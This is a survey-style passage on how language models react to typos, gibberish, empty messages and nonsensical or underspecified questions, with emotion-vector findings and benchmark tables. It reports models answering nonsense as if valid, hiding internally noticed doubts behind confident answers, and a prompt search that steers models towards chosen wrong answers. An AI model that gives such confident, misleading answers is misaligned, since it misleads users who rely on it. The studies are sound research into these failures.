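Two of their examples involve faulty input. When a user asked about a contract that was not attached, the "surprised" vector hardly reacted to the message but rose sharply in the model's reasoning, at words such as "I don't see". Another user wrote technical-sounding nonsense about sorting data "by temporal coefficients" and an algorithm that returned "blue values". The "afraid" vector became active while the model considered whether the user might be unwell, and "loving" became active when the model planned to reply patiently and admit that the description was unclear.

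That sequence resembles how a kind person might react. But the vectors also respond to emotions that the text only mentions, so the activity of the "afraid" vector may partly reflect the topic of the model's reasoning. Sofroniew and colleagues found these examples by searching more than 6,000 test transcripts for the ones where each vector was most active, so the examples show that such reactions occur, but not how often.

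Soligo and colleagues found signs in Gemma, too, that distress involves more than word choice. A network processes each token through a stack of layers, and the last ones are closest to the choice of the next word. Training only layers 30 to 35 reduced Gemma's distress nearly as well as training all the layers, while training only the layers from 40 onwards did not work well. If the training had just replaced distressed words with calm ones, changing the late layers would probably have been enough. The training also lowered a separate measure of emotion in the middle layers.

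However, the emotion vectors differ clearly from human emotions. A frightened person usually stays frightened for a while, even when talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting mood of this kind in the model and found no convincing evidence of one. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, although the model can look back at earlier text to recover what a character felt. The vectors also aren't specific to the Assistant, since the researchers found nearly the same ones when they replaced the user and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". This supports the view that the model treats the Assistant much like any other character.

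*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these results with emotions in animals and people, which reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. It finds that Claude's emotion vectors change the output without this reorganisation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that the evidence concerns concepts of emotion rather than complete artificial emotions. Both papers seem right. The model's reactions resemble human ones in more than wording, because abstract representations of human emotions help determine what it writes, but this is far from showing that it processes emotions as a brain does.

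### Whether anything is felt

Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings don't imply any subjective experience. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether Gemma's distress reflects coherent internal states, deliberate roleplay or patterns learned from how people express frustration. Marks and colleagues say that Anthropic considers it plausible, but highly uncertain, that AI systems have conscious experiences.

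A model trained on human text could write about "existential dread" whether or not it felt any, because people write about it. Its statements about itself therefore may not show what it feels, though some earlier researchers have proposed relying on them as the most practical evidence available. Further training can also change such statements easily. Gemma almost stopped expressing distress after training on 280 pairs of puzzle replies, but its calmer replies are no better evidence about its feelings than the distressed ones were.

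## How do models handle typos, gibberish and empty messages?

Someone who types "gardne" instead of "garden" has only swapped two letters, but the model may receive four tokens in place of one. A byte-pair tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, and a typo can block the later ones. The table shows how this works with five invented merges. (A real tokenizer has tens of thousands or more.)

| Merge | "garden" | "gardne" |
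|---|---|---|
| Start | g, a, r, d, e, n | g, a, r, d, n, e |
| e + n | g, a, r, d, en | no change |
| g + a | ga, r, d, en | ga, r, d, n, e |
| ga + r | gar, d, en | gar, d, n, e |
| d + en | gar, den | no change |
| gar + den | garden | no change |

In "gardne", the tokenizer can't form "en", so it can't build "den" and then "garden". The network instead starts from the embeddings of "gar", "d", "n" and "e", tokens that also occur in many unrelated words. It has to infer from these tokens and the surrounding text that the user meant "garden". Pre-training on misspelt text rewards a network that can do this. The task gets harder as typos accumulate, because the surrounding words are then misspelt too.

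### What typos cost

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much typos lowered the performance of 18 open models on tasks in 12 languages. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Half were base models, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good replies.

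Their software imitates human typing errors by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, adding a letter, dropping one, or swapping two adjacent letters that different hands would type. The chance that it picks a word is proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word gets a typo 1.5 times as often as a four-letter word. It leaves numbers alone because changing them would change the question. Readers judged an average of 10 out of 15 English sentences natural, compared with 4.8 when the software ignored the keyboard layout.

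Zhao and colleagues put typos only in the test questions, not in the instructions. At a typo rate of 10 percent, or one typo for every ten words, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7 and 9.9 percent of their average score, depending on the model. Losses were larger at higher typo rates, as these scores for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in English, German, French and Hindi show.

| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
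|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Exam questions (MMMLU) | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| Grade-school maths (MGSM) | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Translation (FLORES-200) | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

These models can recover much of the damaged text. The Qwen models scored about 40 on the maths problems with clean text and still scored about 27 with seven typos for every ten words. But even one typo in ten words, which an ordinary reader would hardly notice, lowered every model's score.

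Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos hurt reasoning tasks most and that XNLI is comparatively robust. But XNLI is less robust than its scores suggest, because guessing among its three possible answers would already score about 33. As the typo rate rose from 10 to 70 percent, the Gemma model's lead over guessing fell from 22.5 points to 9.9.

The simulated typos may also be too mild. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history and with random letter changes. The keyboard typos did the least damage in 12 of the 15 comparisons. On maths at the 70 percent rate, the model scored 38.8 with keyboard typos, 16.4 with the Wikipedia errors and 12.0 with random changes. Part of the gap between the keyboard typos and the Wikipedia errors exists because some of the Wikipedia edits replace a whole word with one that means something else.

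Larger models usually lost less of their score to typos. At the 10 percent rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 percent and the largest lost 3.7 percent. OLMo followed the same pattern, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7 percent. More worked examples in the prompt raised the multilingual models' scores up to a point, but the loss from typos stayed about the same.

Language made a difference too. At the same rate, the Gemma models lost 10.6 percent of their score in Bengali and 11.9 percent in Russian, but gained 2 percent in English, presumably by chance. The Qwen models lost 5.6 percent in English, more than they lost in French, German or Russian, which doesn't fit Zhao and colleagues' description of English as consistently among the most robust languages.

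Zhao and colleagues found similar results on a harder test, in which they gave three Qwen models 60 competition problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME in five languages. Accuracy generally fell as typos increased, most of all in Russian and Bengali. All these models are small by current standards and date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the losses may differ for the strongest models of 2026.

### Does training help?

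Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text without making the models more robust to typos. The tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 on the maths problems at a 40 percent typo rate. Tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, since a model that starts at 48 has more points to lose than one that starts at 20. Still, the result fits the idea that models learn to read misspelt text in pre-training, and that post-training mainly determines what they do with it.

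Zhao and colleagues suspect that developers tune their models on prompts that are too clean. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested whether tuning on damaged instructions helps. They took about 123,000 instructions with replies and damaged none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions. They left the replies intact, so the model learned to give good replies to damaged instructions.

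They used six kinds of damage: removing function words such as "the" and "of", shuffling words, deleting words, replacing words, inserting words and adding misspellings. Every kind except the first affected about a quarter of the words in an instruction. One shuffled example reads "Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier , the to understand form." They trained four base models, two Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3.1, and tested them on instructions with the same kinds of damage.

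The clearest effect was on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Clean test | Test at the highest noise level |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.7 | 54.9 |
| Clean instructions only | 66.8 | 50.6 |
| A quarter damaged | 66.7 | 52.4 |
| Half damaged | 67.0 | 54.8 |

Training on clean instructions made this model worse at noisy ones. When half of the training instructions were damaged, it did as well on noisy instructions as the base model, so noisy training prevented a loss here but didn't add a new skill. Llama 3.1 8B had no such loss, scoring 55.0 at the highest noise level before training, 56.5 after clean training and 56.8 after training on only damaged instructions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the training mix changed the scores of both models by less than one point.

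The results on GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, are hard to believe. The base Qwen model scored 79.9 on the clean test, 12.5 at 25 percent noise and 42.7 at 100 percent. Scores should not rise this much as noise increases, so these figures probably reflect a scoring problem. Alajrami and colleagues claim only that noisy training can help in some cases, which is about as much as the other two tests support.

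### Typos and stray spaces in patients' messages

Typos can change the medical advice a model gives. In *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, Zewe describes an MIT study in which researchers added details with no clinical meaning to patients' messages, such as typos, extra white space, and uncertain, dramatic or informal language. These additions could make the models' treatment recommendations less accurate.

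Models more often told patients to look after themselves when the text contained typos, extra white space or slang, and these changes affected women more (HealthDay, 2025). Extra white space alone increased wrong recommendations of less care for female patients by more than 5 percent, according to Medical Economics. Abinitha Gourabathina, who led the study, said that failing to send someone to a doctor does far more harm than sending someone unnecessarily.

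Clinicians may also react to how a patient writes, so a fair test of models needs clinicians for comparison. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians and models read versions of the same cases and decided whether the patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit or needed further resources. When only the patient's gender or style of language changed, the models changed their recommendations more than the clinicians did.

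*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) says that models handle slang and typos better than earlier language systems, which seems right. But when a typo makes a program fail, the failure is often visible. A model can understand nearly all of the message and still give slightly different advice than it would have given without the typo, in the same confident prose. The patient can't notice the error without also seeing a reply to a clean copy of the message.

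Some apparent failures on untidy input have more to do with how researchers score the answers. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen et al., 2025) tested small models on multiple-choice questions with altered spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". Llama 3.2 3B's score on a common-sense test fell from 62 to 34 percent, and Gemma 3 1B's fell from 43 percent to zero.

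A model that had stopped understanding the questions would still have got some right by chance, so a score of zero suggests that it answered in a form the scoring program rejected. Tokenizers often attach a space to the front of the next word, so a stray space at the end of a prompt can make the usual answer token unlikely. When Yao and colleagues limited the output to permitted answers and listed them in the prompt, Gemma's score recovered to over 40 percent and Llama's to 56 percent. The models had kept most of their knowledge, but a program that reads their answers would still have failed on the original ones.

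### Forty random tokens

Many models keep their replies to gibberish fairly short. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied the exceptions, in which a model writes 20,000 tokens or more (very roughly 15,000 English words) in reply to a meaningless string.

To make a random prompt, the RareTrap method draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into 40 points in a small model's token embedding space. It then picks the token nearest to each point and joins the 40 tokens to form the prompt. The result is a short jumble of characters from several writing systems, with no clear request.

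Some models typically gave short replies to such prompts. The median reply was about 325 tokens for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and fewer than 70 for OLMo-3-7B. Nine out of ten replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort had fewer than 878 tokens. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting wrote more, with nine out of ten replies under 3,706 tokens, including reasoning that the user never sees.

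Very long replies can be so rare that random sampling hardly ever finds one. RareTrap therefore approaches them in stages. With Claude at high effort, the software began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies, which had at least 878 tokens. It made small random changes to those prompts and accepted a change only if the new reply was also that long, until it had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new replies had at least 1,719 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens, and in the last group 335 of 1,000 replies reached 20,000. The estimated probability is the product of the shares at each stage:

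0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This is about one prompt in 3,000. The whole procedure took 3,700 calls, and the same number of purely random prompts would probably have produced only one or two such replies.

Eshra and colleagues also measured repetition in the open models, using a score that approaches 1 when a reply consists of the same short sequences repeated. The table gives the probability that a reply has at least 20,000 tokens and the probability that its repetition score is at least 0.99. All the models received prompts from the same random source.

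| Model | 20,000 tokens or more | Extreme repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.385 | 0.445 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.160 | 0.225 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 0.013 | Not measured |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.009 | 0.018 |
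| Qwen3-14B | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.0003 | Not measured |

Phi-4-reasoning, an open Microsoft model, ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. Eshra and colleagues link this to earlier findings that reasoning models keep going too long on trivial or broken input. Training only on solvable problems may contribute. But the result could also come from how they ran the model, and they did not report how it behaved on ordinary questions under the same settings.

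The probabilities depend heavily on how the software generates the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that they are not estimates of how often models do this in real use. Nemotron Nano's probability of a very long reply rose from 0.009 to 0.545 when the software used that model's own token embeddings instead of the small model's. Longer prompts made such replies rarer in Qwen3-14B and more common in the DeepSeek model. A user who leans on the keyboard produces a different kind of prompt, probably shorter and in one alphabet.

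The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the random prompts sent to Claude, so Claude's low figure in the comparison with GPT-5.4 partly reflects the filter. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling for only four combinations of model and behaviour. The methods agreed in those four cases, but that doesn't confirm RareTrap's estimates for much rarer events.

### Knowing when to stop

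Many of the runaway replies contain the right response to gibberish. A DeepSeek model tried to identify the characters in its prompt, then wrote "I'm confused" and added that it needed to stop, but it continued for about 18,000 more tokens until it hit the limit. Nemotron Nano reasoned that it should ask for clarification, but then that the user might still expect an answer. It used the remaining 19,500 tokens on possible explanations for the input, such as a corrupted file.

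Qwen3.5-9B went further and composed its clarifying question. It labelled the text as final, decided to make it more concise, then to add "How can I help?", and repeated these steps until it reached the limit. In another reply, the same model checked whether to mention that it could write stories. It then checked more than 370 other things, including poems, dragons, phoenixes, prayer and death, and answered "No. Okay." each time.

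Other replies drifted away from the prompt altogether. Mistral invented a user who asked about the history of the United States, and then answered at length. OLMo correctly described its prompt as encoded text, started to list the unusual characters, got stuck on one of them, and ended with thousands of lion emojis. (Eshra and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate patterns, so they don't show how common each pattern is.)

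A language model can write "I need to stop here" and keep going, because those words make the end token more likely only as far as training has linked the two. If the previous fifty sentences each began with "Wait", another such sentence is a very likely continuation. In people, deciding to stop and stopping are closely connected, so a person who says "I should stop" usually does.

The experiment's settings may have made loops more common. Eshra and colleagues set the open models to always choose the most probable token, so no random choice could break a repeating pattern. GPT-5.4 and Claude ran with their providers' usual random sampling and still produced some very long replies, though less often than most of the open models.

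A reply that fails to stop tends to run to the developer's token limit. The DeepSeek model exceeded 20,000 tokens on 16 percent of the prompts and 100,000 tokens on 11.5 percent. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that hit the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user got no visible text.

A model can give a good final answer even after reasoning for too long. In one case, Nemotron-3.5 generated more than 14,000 tokens of reasoning, most of it severely repetitive, before it recovered and politely asked the user to rephrase the message in plain text. A user who saw only the answer would have noticed no problem other than the delay.

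### "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

Unlike random tokens, a meaningless string of real words can follow a familiar grammatical order, and a model may answer it anyway. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?". A model answered "France" to both.

Shaib and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate a sentence pattern with a topic. If most questions with the pattern adverb-verb-name-verb are about countries, a model may answer with a country because of the pattern alone. To test this, they trained OLMo 2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place belongs to. Each type of fact always appeared in the same sentence pattern, which made the association much stronger than in ordinary text.

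They then changed the wording. Some test prompts replaced words with synonyms. Others used antonyms, which kept the pattern but spoiled the meaning (as in "Where is Paris undefined?"). Others used random words of the same parts of speech, and some asked the question in a different pattern. They also tried each fact in a pattern from another topic. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer.

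| Wording | Topic's own pattern | Another topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Rephrased | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The antonym result is good evidence for the theory. Replacing the key words with their opposites hardly affected the answers, but using another topic's pattern cut the success rate sharply, even when the meaning stayed the same.

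The random-word result, which corresponds to the Paris example, doesn't fit the theory. The model gave the expected answer only 13 percent of the time, and the topic's own pattern made that answer less likely than another pattern did. The smaller models gave it 22 to 27 percent of the time, again with no advantage for the topic's own pattern. Zewe writes in MIT News that the models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense, which is true of the antonyms but not of the random words.

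When a model does reply "France" to the nonsense question, it may be responding more to the name "Paris" than to the grammar. "Paris" is the only informative word in the question, and "France" is a reasonable guess at what somebody who mentions Paris wants to hear. This resembles the noisy-channel calculation that picks the better of two poor readings because there is no third.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models, including GPT-4o from 2024, on two classification tasks. They damaged the instructions in the same ways but left the text to be classified intact. When they put synonyms in the instructions for judging whether a tweet is positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with patterns it could already handle and 0.36 with others. This looks like the effect in OLMo, but Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that its training included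 these patterns.

On the other task, which asked how two sentences relate, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with instructions made of random words and only 0.44 with synonyms. Random words shouldn't be clearer than synonyms, but the scoring program only searched the output for the correct label, so the difference may come from how GPT-4o phrased its answers. GPT-4o could also work out much of the task from the two sentences, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it was following the pattern.

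### System prompts about something else

Clear questions can also come with unrelated text. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for irrelevant system prompts that would improve a model's answers. These prompts were readable English about a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice, and told the model to answer the user directly.

A Qwen model wrote 24 such prompts for each test. A filter removed any that contained forbidden words, such as "calculate" or "number" for a maths test. The software tried the remaining prompts on sample questions, kept the best five and had the Qwen model write 24 variations on them. After three rounds, it used separate questions to choose the best prompt, then scored that prompt on a final set of questions that the search had not used.

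The irrelevant prompts scored surprisingly well. The table shows average scores over seven tests of maths, reasoning and knowledge. PromptWizard is an existing program that optimises a relevant prompt for each test. The general-purpose prompts give advice such as "think step by step", and the table shows the best-scoring one for each model.

| Model | Irrelevant prompt | PromptWizard | Best general-purpose prompt |
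|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7 | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| Llama | 37.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| OLMo | 57.8 | 58.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 60.1 |

For the largest model, one irrelevant prompt shared across all seven tests did as well as a separate one for each. The search tried many prompts and kept the best, so this doesn't show that arbitrary text helps a model. A typical irrelevant prompt may do nothing or make things worse. The main comparison also leaves out the models' scores without a system prompt. Some of the general-purpose advice prompts may have harmed the 27-billion-parameter model, which scored 54 percent on grade-school maths with one of them and 92 percent with an irrelevant prompt.

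Batorski and colleagues used the same search to push models towards particular wrong answers. They found prompts that made a model choose option A, or give an even number or a prime, usually more reliably than a direct order. Some of these supposedly irrelevant prompts hinted indirectly at the target answer. For option A, the search tended to select prompts about coming first.

Leftover text in a prompt can affect a model's answers. For example, a paragraph left in the system prompt from an earlier product might raise or lower the new product's accuracy, and developers can't tell which by reading it.

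### When the message is empty

If a user presses "send" without typing, the server may reject the message. If it doesn't, the model still receives the system prompt and the chat template's markers, so it continues a transcript in which the user has said nothing. It is likely to greet the user or ask what they need.

The result changes if the sequence stops earlier. *Magpie*, a 2024 project, gave a chat model only the part of the template that comes before a user's message. The sequence ended with the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model wrote a question a user might ask. The researchers collected these questions and the model's answers as training data for other models.

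The user's turn came next in the transcript, so the model wrote it. Similarly, if a developer's code leaves out the Assistant's marker after an empty message, the model may write a question as if it were the user.

Code that checks only whether a message contains any characters will miss some nearly empty messages, such as the three dashes that led Claude Opus 5 to write stories and research logs.

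## Do models notice when a question makes no sense?

An incoherent question is harder to catch than a string like "sshdhdh" because it has ordinary words in an ordinary order, like an answerable question. In training text, a well-formed question presumably gets an attempted answer far more often than a reply calling it meaningless. To object, a model has to work out what an answer would require and find that there can't be one.

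The question "What is the value of a?" has no definite answer if a is undefined. A sensible reply would say that a could be any number and ask for the rest of the problem. When Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave this question to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, it generated thousands of tokens over several minutes and then answered 2. Across 50 formulas with undefined variables, DeepSeek-R1 objected to 6 percent and GPT-4o to 70 percent.

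### A hundred nonsense questions

Peter Gostev's benchmark BullshitBench v2 (2026) tests how models respond to nonsense in specialist language. It has 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Each puts real terms from the field into a sentence that looks legitimate but means nothing. Three judge models grade every reply, according to Arena, a company that ranks AI models. The grade depends on whether the model objects clearly, flags some problem but still works with the premise, or treats the question as valid.

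The test covered 88 configurations, each of them a model at a particular reasoning setting. Clear objections ranged from 2 to 91 percent.

| Developer | Share of clear objections |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91%; Claude Opus 4.1: 43% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5: 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 with several agents: 67%; with one agent: 56% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 48%; o3: 26%; GPT-4o: 12%; GPT-4o-mini: 2% |
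| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 48%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 20%; Gemma 3 27B: 3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2: 13% |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5: 4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large: 2% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, so these scores describe early 2026 and not the current state.

Most of the progress is recent. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 74 or 79 percent (Arena gives both figures). Arena writes that OpenAI's and Google's models have not improved much, but this understates OpenAI's rise from 12 to 48 percent. Google's scores rose from 15 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48, then fell to 37. With only 100 questions, a score near 50 percent can be off by about 10 points by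 chance, so Google's drop may be noise.

Larger models tended to object more often, but size explains only part of the spread. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and scored 13 percent, while Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion and scored 78 percent. Arena concludes that developers can train models to object. The jump between Claude generations fits that conclusion, although the scores can't show which part of Anthropic's training caused it.

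### Noticing a flaw and saying so

A model might notice that a question is nonsense and try to help anyway. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on an independent blog, re-examined 8,000 of the benchmark's published replies and argues that the score reflects both whether a model notices the nonsense and how bluntly it objects. The judges' instructions give zero points to a reply that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, wrote that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and devised a way to score a board resolution by it. All three judges gave the reply zero, the same score a reply gets when the model notices nothing.

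Such cases seem to be fairly rare. Among the 3,242 replies graded as accepting the nonsense, Ashita Orbis found explicit phrases such as "not a real concept" in 194, or 6 percent. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" and "analogy" brought the figure to 25 percent. But those words were nearly twice as common in replies that accepted the nonsense as in replies that clearly objected, so they are poor evidence of noticing. (A search for phrases also misses any model that noticed the flaw and wrote nothing about it.)

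Giving partial credit for the 194 replies would hardly change the ranking. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's average would rise from 1.35 to 1.36, OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78 and DeepSeek's from 0.43 to 0.48.

The strict scoring also makes sense from the user's point of view, because someone who asks about an invented medical concept and receives a treatment plan can be harmed even if the reply calls the term unusual. Ashita Orbis accepts this argument. The critique makes a stronger point about the benchmark's charts, which label the result a "detection rate" when it measures how often a model clearly objects. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of flawed requests for recommendations, scores detection separately, then scores a later step only for the flaws that the model detected.

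The judges are another weak point. Arena reports that they agree about 80 percent of the time, while Ashita Orbis found some disagreement on 30 percent of replies. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.664. It rises to 0.796 if disagreements between neighbouring grades count less. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions.

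Such errors could reorder two models that are a few points apart, but they can't explain the gap between 13 and 91 percent. Favouritism doesn't explain Anthropic's lead either, because the Claude judge scored Claude models slightly lower than the other two judges did. The GPT judge seemed to favour OpenAI's models, scoring them 0.26 points higher than the other judges did.

Ashita Orbis attributes Claude's scores partly to Anthropic's published emphasis on honesty over agreeable answers. Copying Claude's replies does not seem to be enough to teach a model to notice nonsensical questions. According to Anthropic, the developers of Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek collected large numbers of conversations with Claude. Their models averaged 0.65 on the benchmark, compared with 0.66 for models with no known link to Claude.

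### Does longer reasoning help?

Arena found that reasoning for longer often doesn't help models catch more nonsense, and that in several model families reasoning made clear objections rarer. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 3 Pro responded to one nonsensical legal question by stating, "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning switched on, it called the same question "magnificent" and built an answer from signalling theory and the psychology of litigation.

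Arena's proposed explanation is that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use a larger reasoning budget to construct an answer rather than to check whether the question makes sense.

But the average effect is small. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of configurations that differed only in their reasoning setting. Reasoning improved the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. On the scale from 0 to 2, the seven Claude pairs gained an average of 0.04 points and the other 18 lost an average of 0.04. Models from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, lost the most, at 0.27 points.

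Ashita Orbis blames the scoring for much of the loss. Reasoning slightly shortened Claude's replies and lengthened other models' replies by an average of 155 characters, and the judges mark down a reply in which the answer outweighs the objection. But the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38, which would account for about 14 percent of the variation. Playing along may also be what makes the replies longer, since it gives a model more to write. Ashita Orbis interprets Gemini's "magnificent" reply as deeper understanding that the scoring failed to credit, but a simpler explanation is that the model played along.

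### Tests with missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one question, a dog owner gives the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine the dog needs, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model could pass by declining to answer, adding a caveat or pointing out what was missing, so a blunt style gave no special advantage.

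Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a DeepSeek model, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average, and their abstention also dropped in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. When s1.1 could reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained equally often or less. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

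This comparison alone can't confirm Arena's explanation, because developers trained both reasoning models to imitate another model's written reasoning rather than rewarding them for solving problems. Tülu 3, an open series with a saved copy of the model from each training stage, provides a more direct test. Abstention mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, though not on questions with missing context, and fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Shi and colleagues saw a much larger drop when they ran that kind of reinforcement learning themselves.

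A model can also pick up the habit from training on another model's replies. Fan and colleagues trained an ordinary Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to unsolvable formulas. On school maths problems with a number missing, the model then wrote longer replies and objected less often.

They made those problems by removing one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. They count a premise as missing if the full problem has exactly one valid answer and the shortened one does not. The complete problems served as controls. The table gives each model's average reply length in tokens and the share of shortened problems that drew an objection.

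| Model | Reasoning model | Length, complete | Length, number missing | Objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B, also made from Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
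| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The three Qwen models give the clearest evidence that reasoning training makes models worse at catching gaps. Fan and colleagues' claim that ordinary models do much better is too broad, though. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-4o still missed more than half of the gaps, and o1, a reasoning model, objected more often than either. On the formulas with undefined letters, o1 objected 78 percent of the time, compared with only 20 percent for Gemini 1.5, an ordinary model.

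### Doubts that never reach the answer

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often contained the right objection. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning step by step, and in 95.5 percent of R1's replies to the shortened problems, it found doubts about whether the problem was solvable. The first doubt came at about the second step on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain from answering.

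Doubts in a model's reasoning are weak evidence that it has noticed a flawed question if it also doubts good ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when they counted the reasoning as part of the reply, more of the apparent abstentions were on answerable questions, especially for s1.1, which was trained in a way that encouraged it to write "Wait" and check itself.

DeepSeek-R1 expressed more doubt when a problem was missing a number. It used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per reply, compared with 4 times when the problem was complete. The replies were also longer, but these words were still about four times as frequent after adjusting for length. So R1's reasoning responded to the missing number, but its final answer usually didn't mention it.

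In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with 83 people, who decided whether each of six questions was answerable and then either answered it or explained what was missing. The participants recognised unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. Models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were worse at abstaining, even though their prompt included a notice that information might be missing. The models typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept reasoning.

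The ordinary versions of those models did not have this weakness and were, overall, better at abstaining than at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the reasoning training caused the difference. That is likely, though two versions of a model can also differ in other parts of their training.

They then trained several small models with a reward that penalises further reasoning after the model has decided whether anything is missing. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7 percent and reasoning became 44 percent shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer. The training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the gain may be smaller on other questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards models for explaining what is missing as well as for abstaining.

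Reasoning seems to help more when the flaw is a false fact. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that models with reasoning were 2 to 11 percent more accurate on questions that presuppose a true or false claim. In *AbstentionBench*, o1 also beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, though not in general. A model can check a false fact against what it learned in training, and extra reasoning gives it more chances to do so. When a number is missing, the model has nothing to recall and can easily use the extra steps to invent one.

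Models with reasoning still failed to challenge 37 to 70 percent of false claims when the wording presupposed them most strongly. They also gave fewer neutral replies, so their mistakes sounded more certain.

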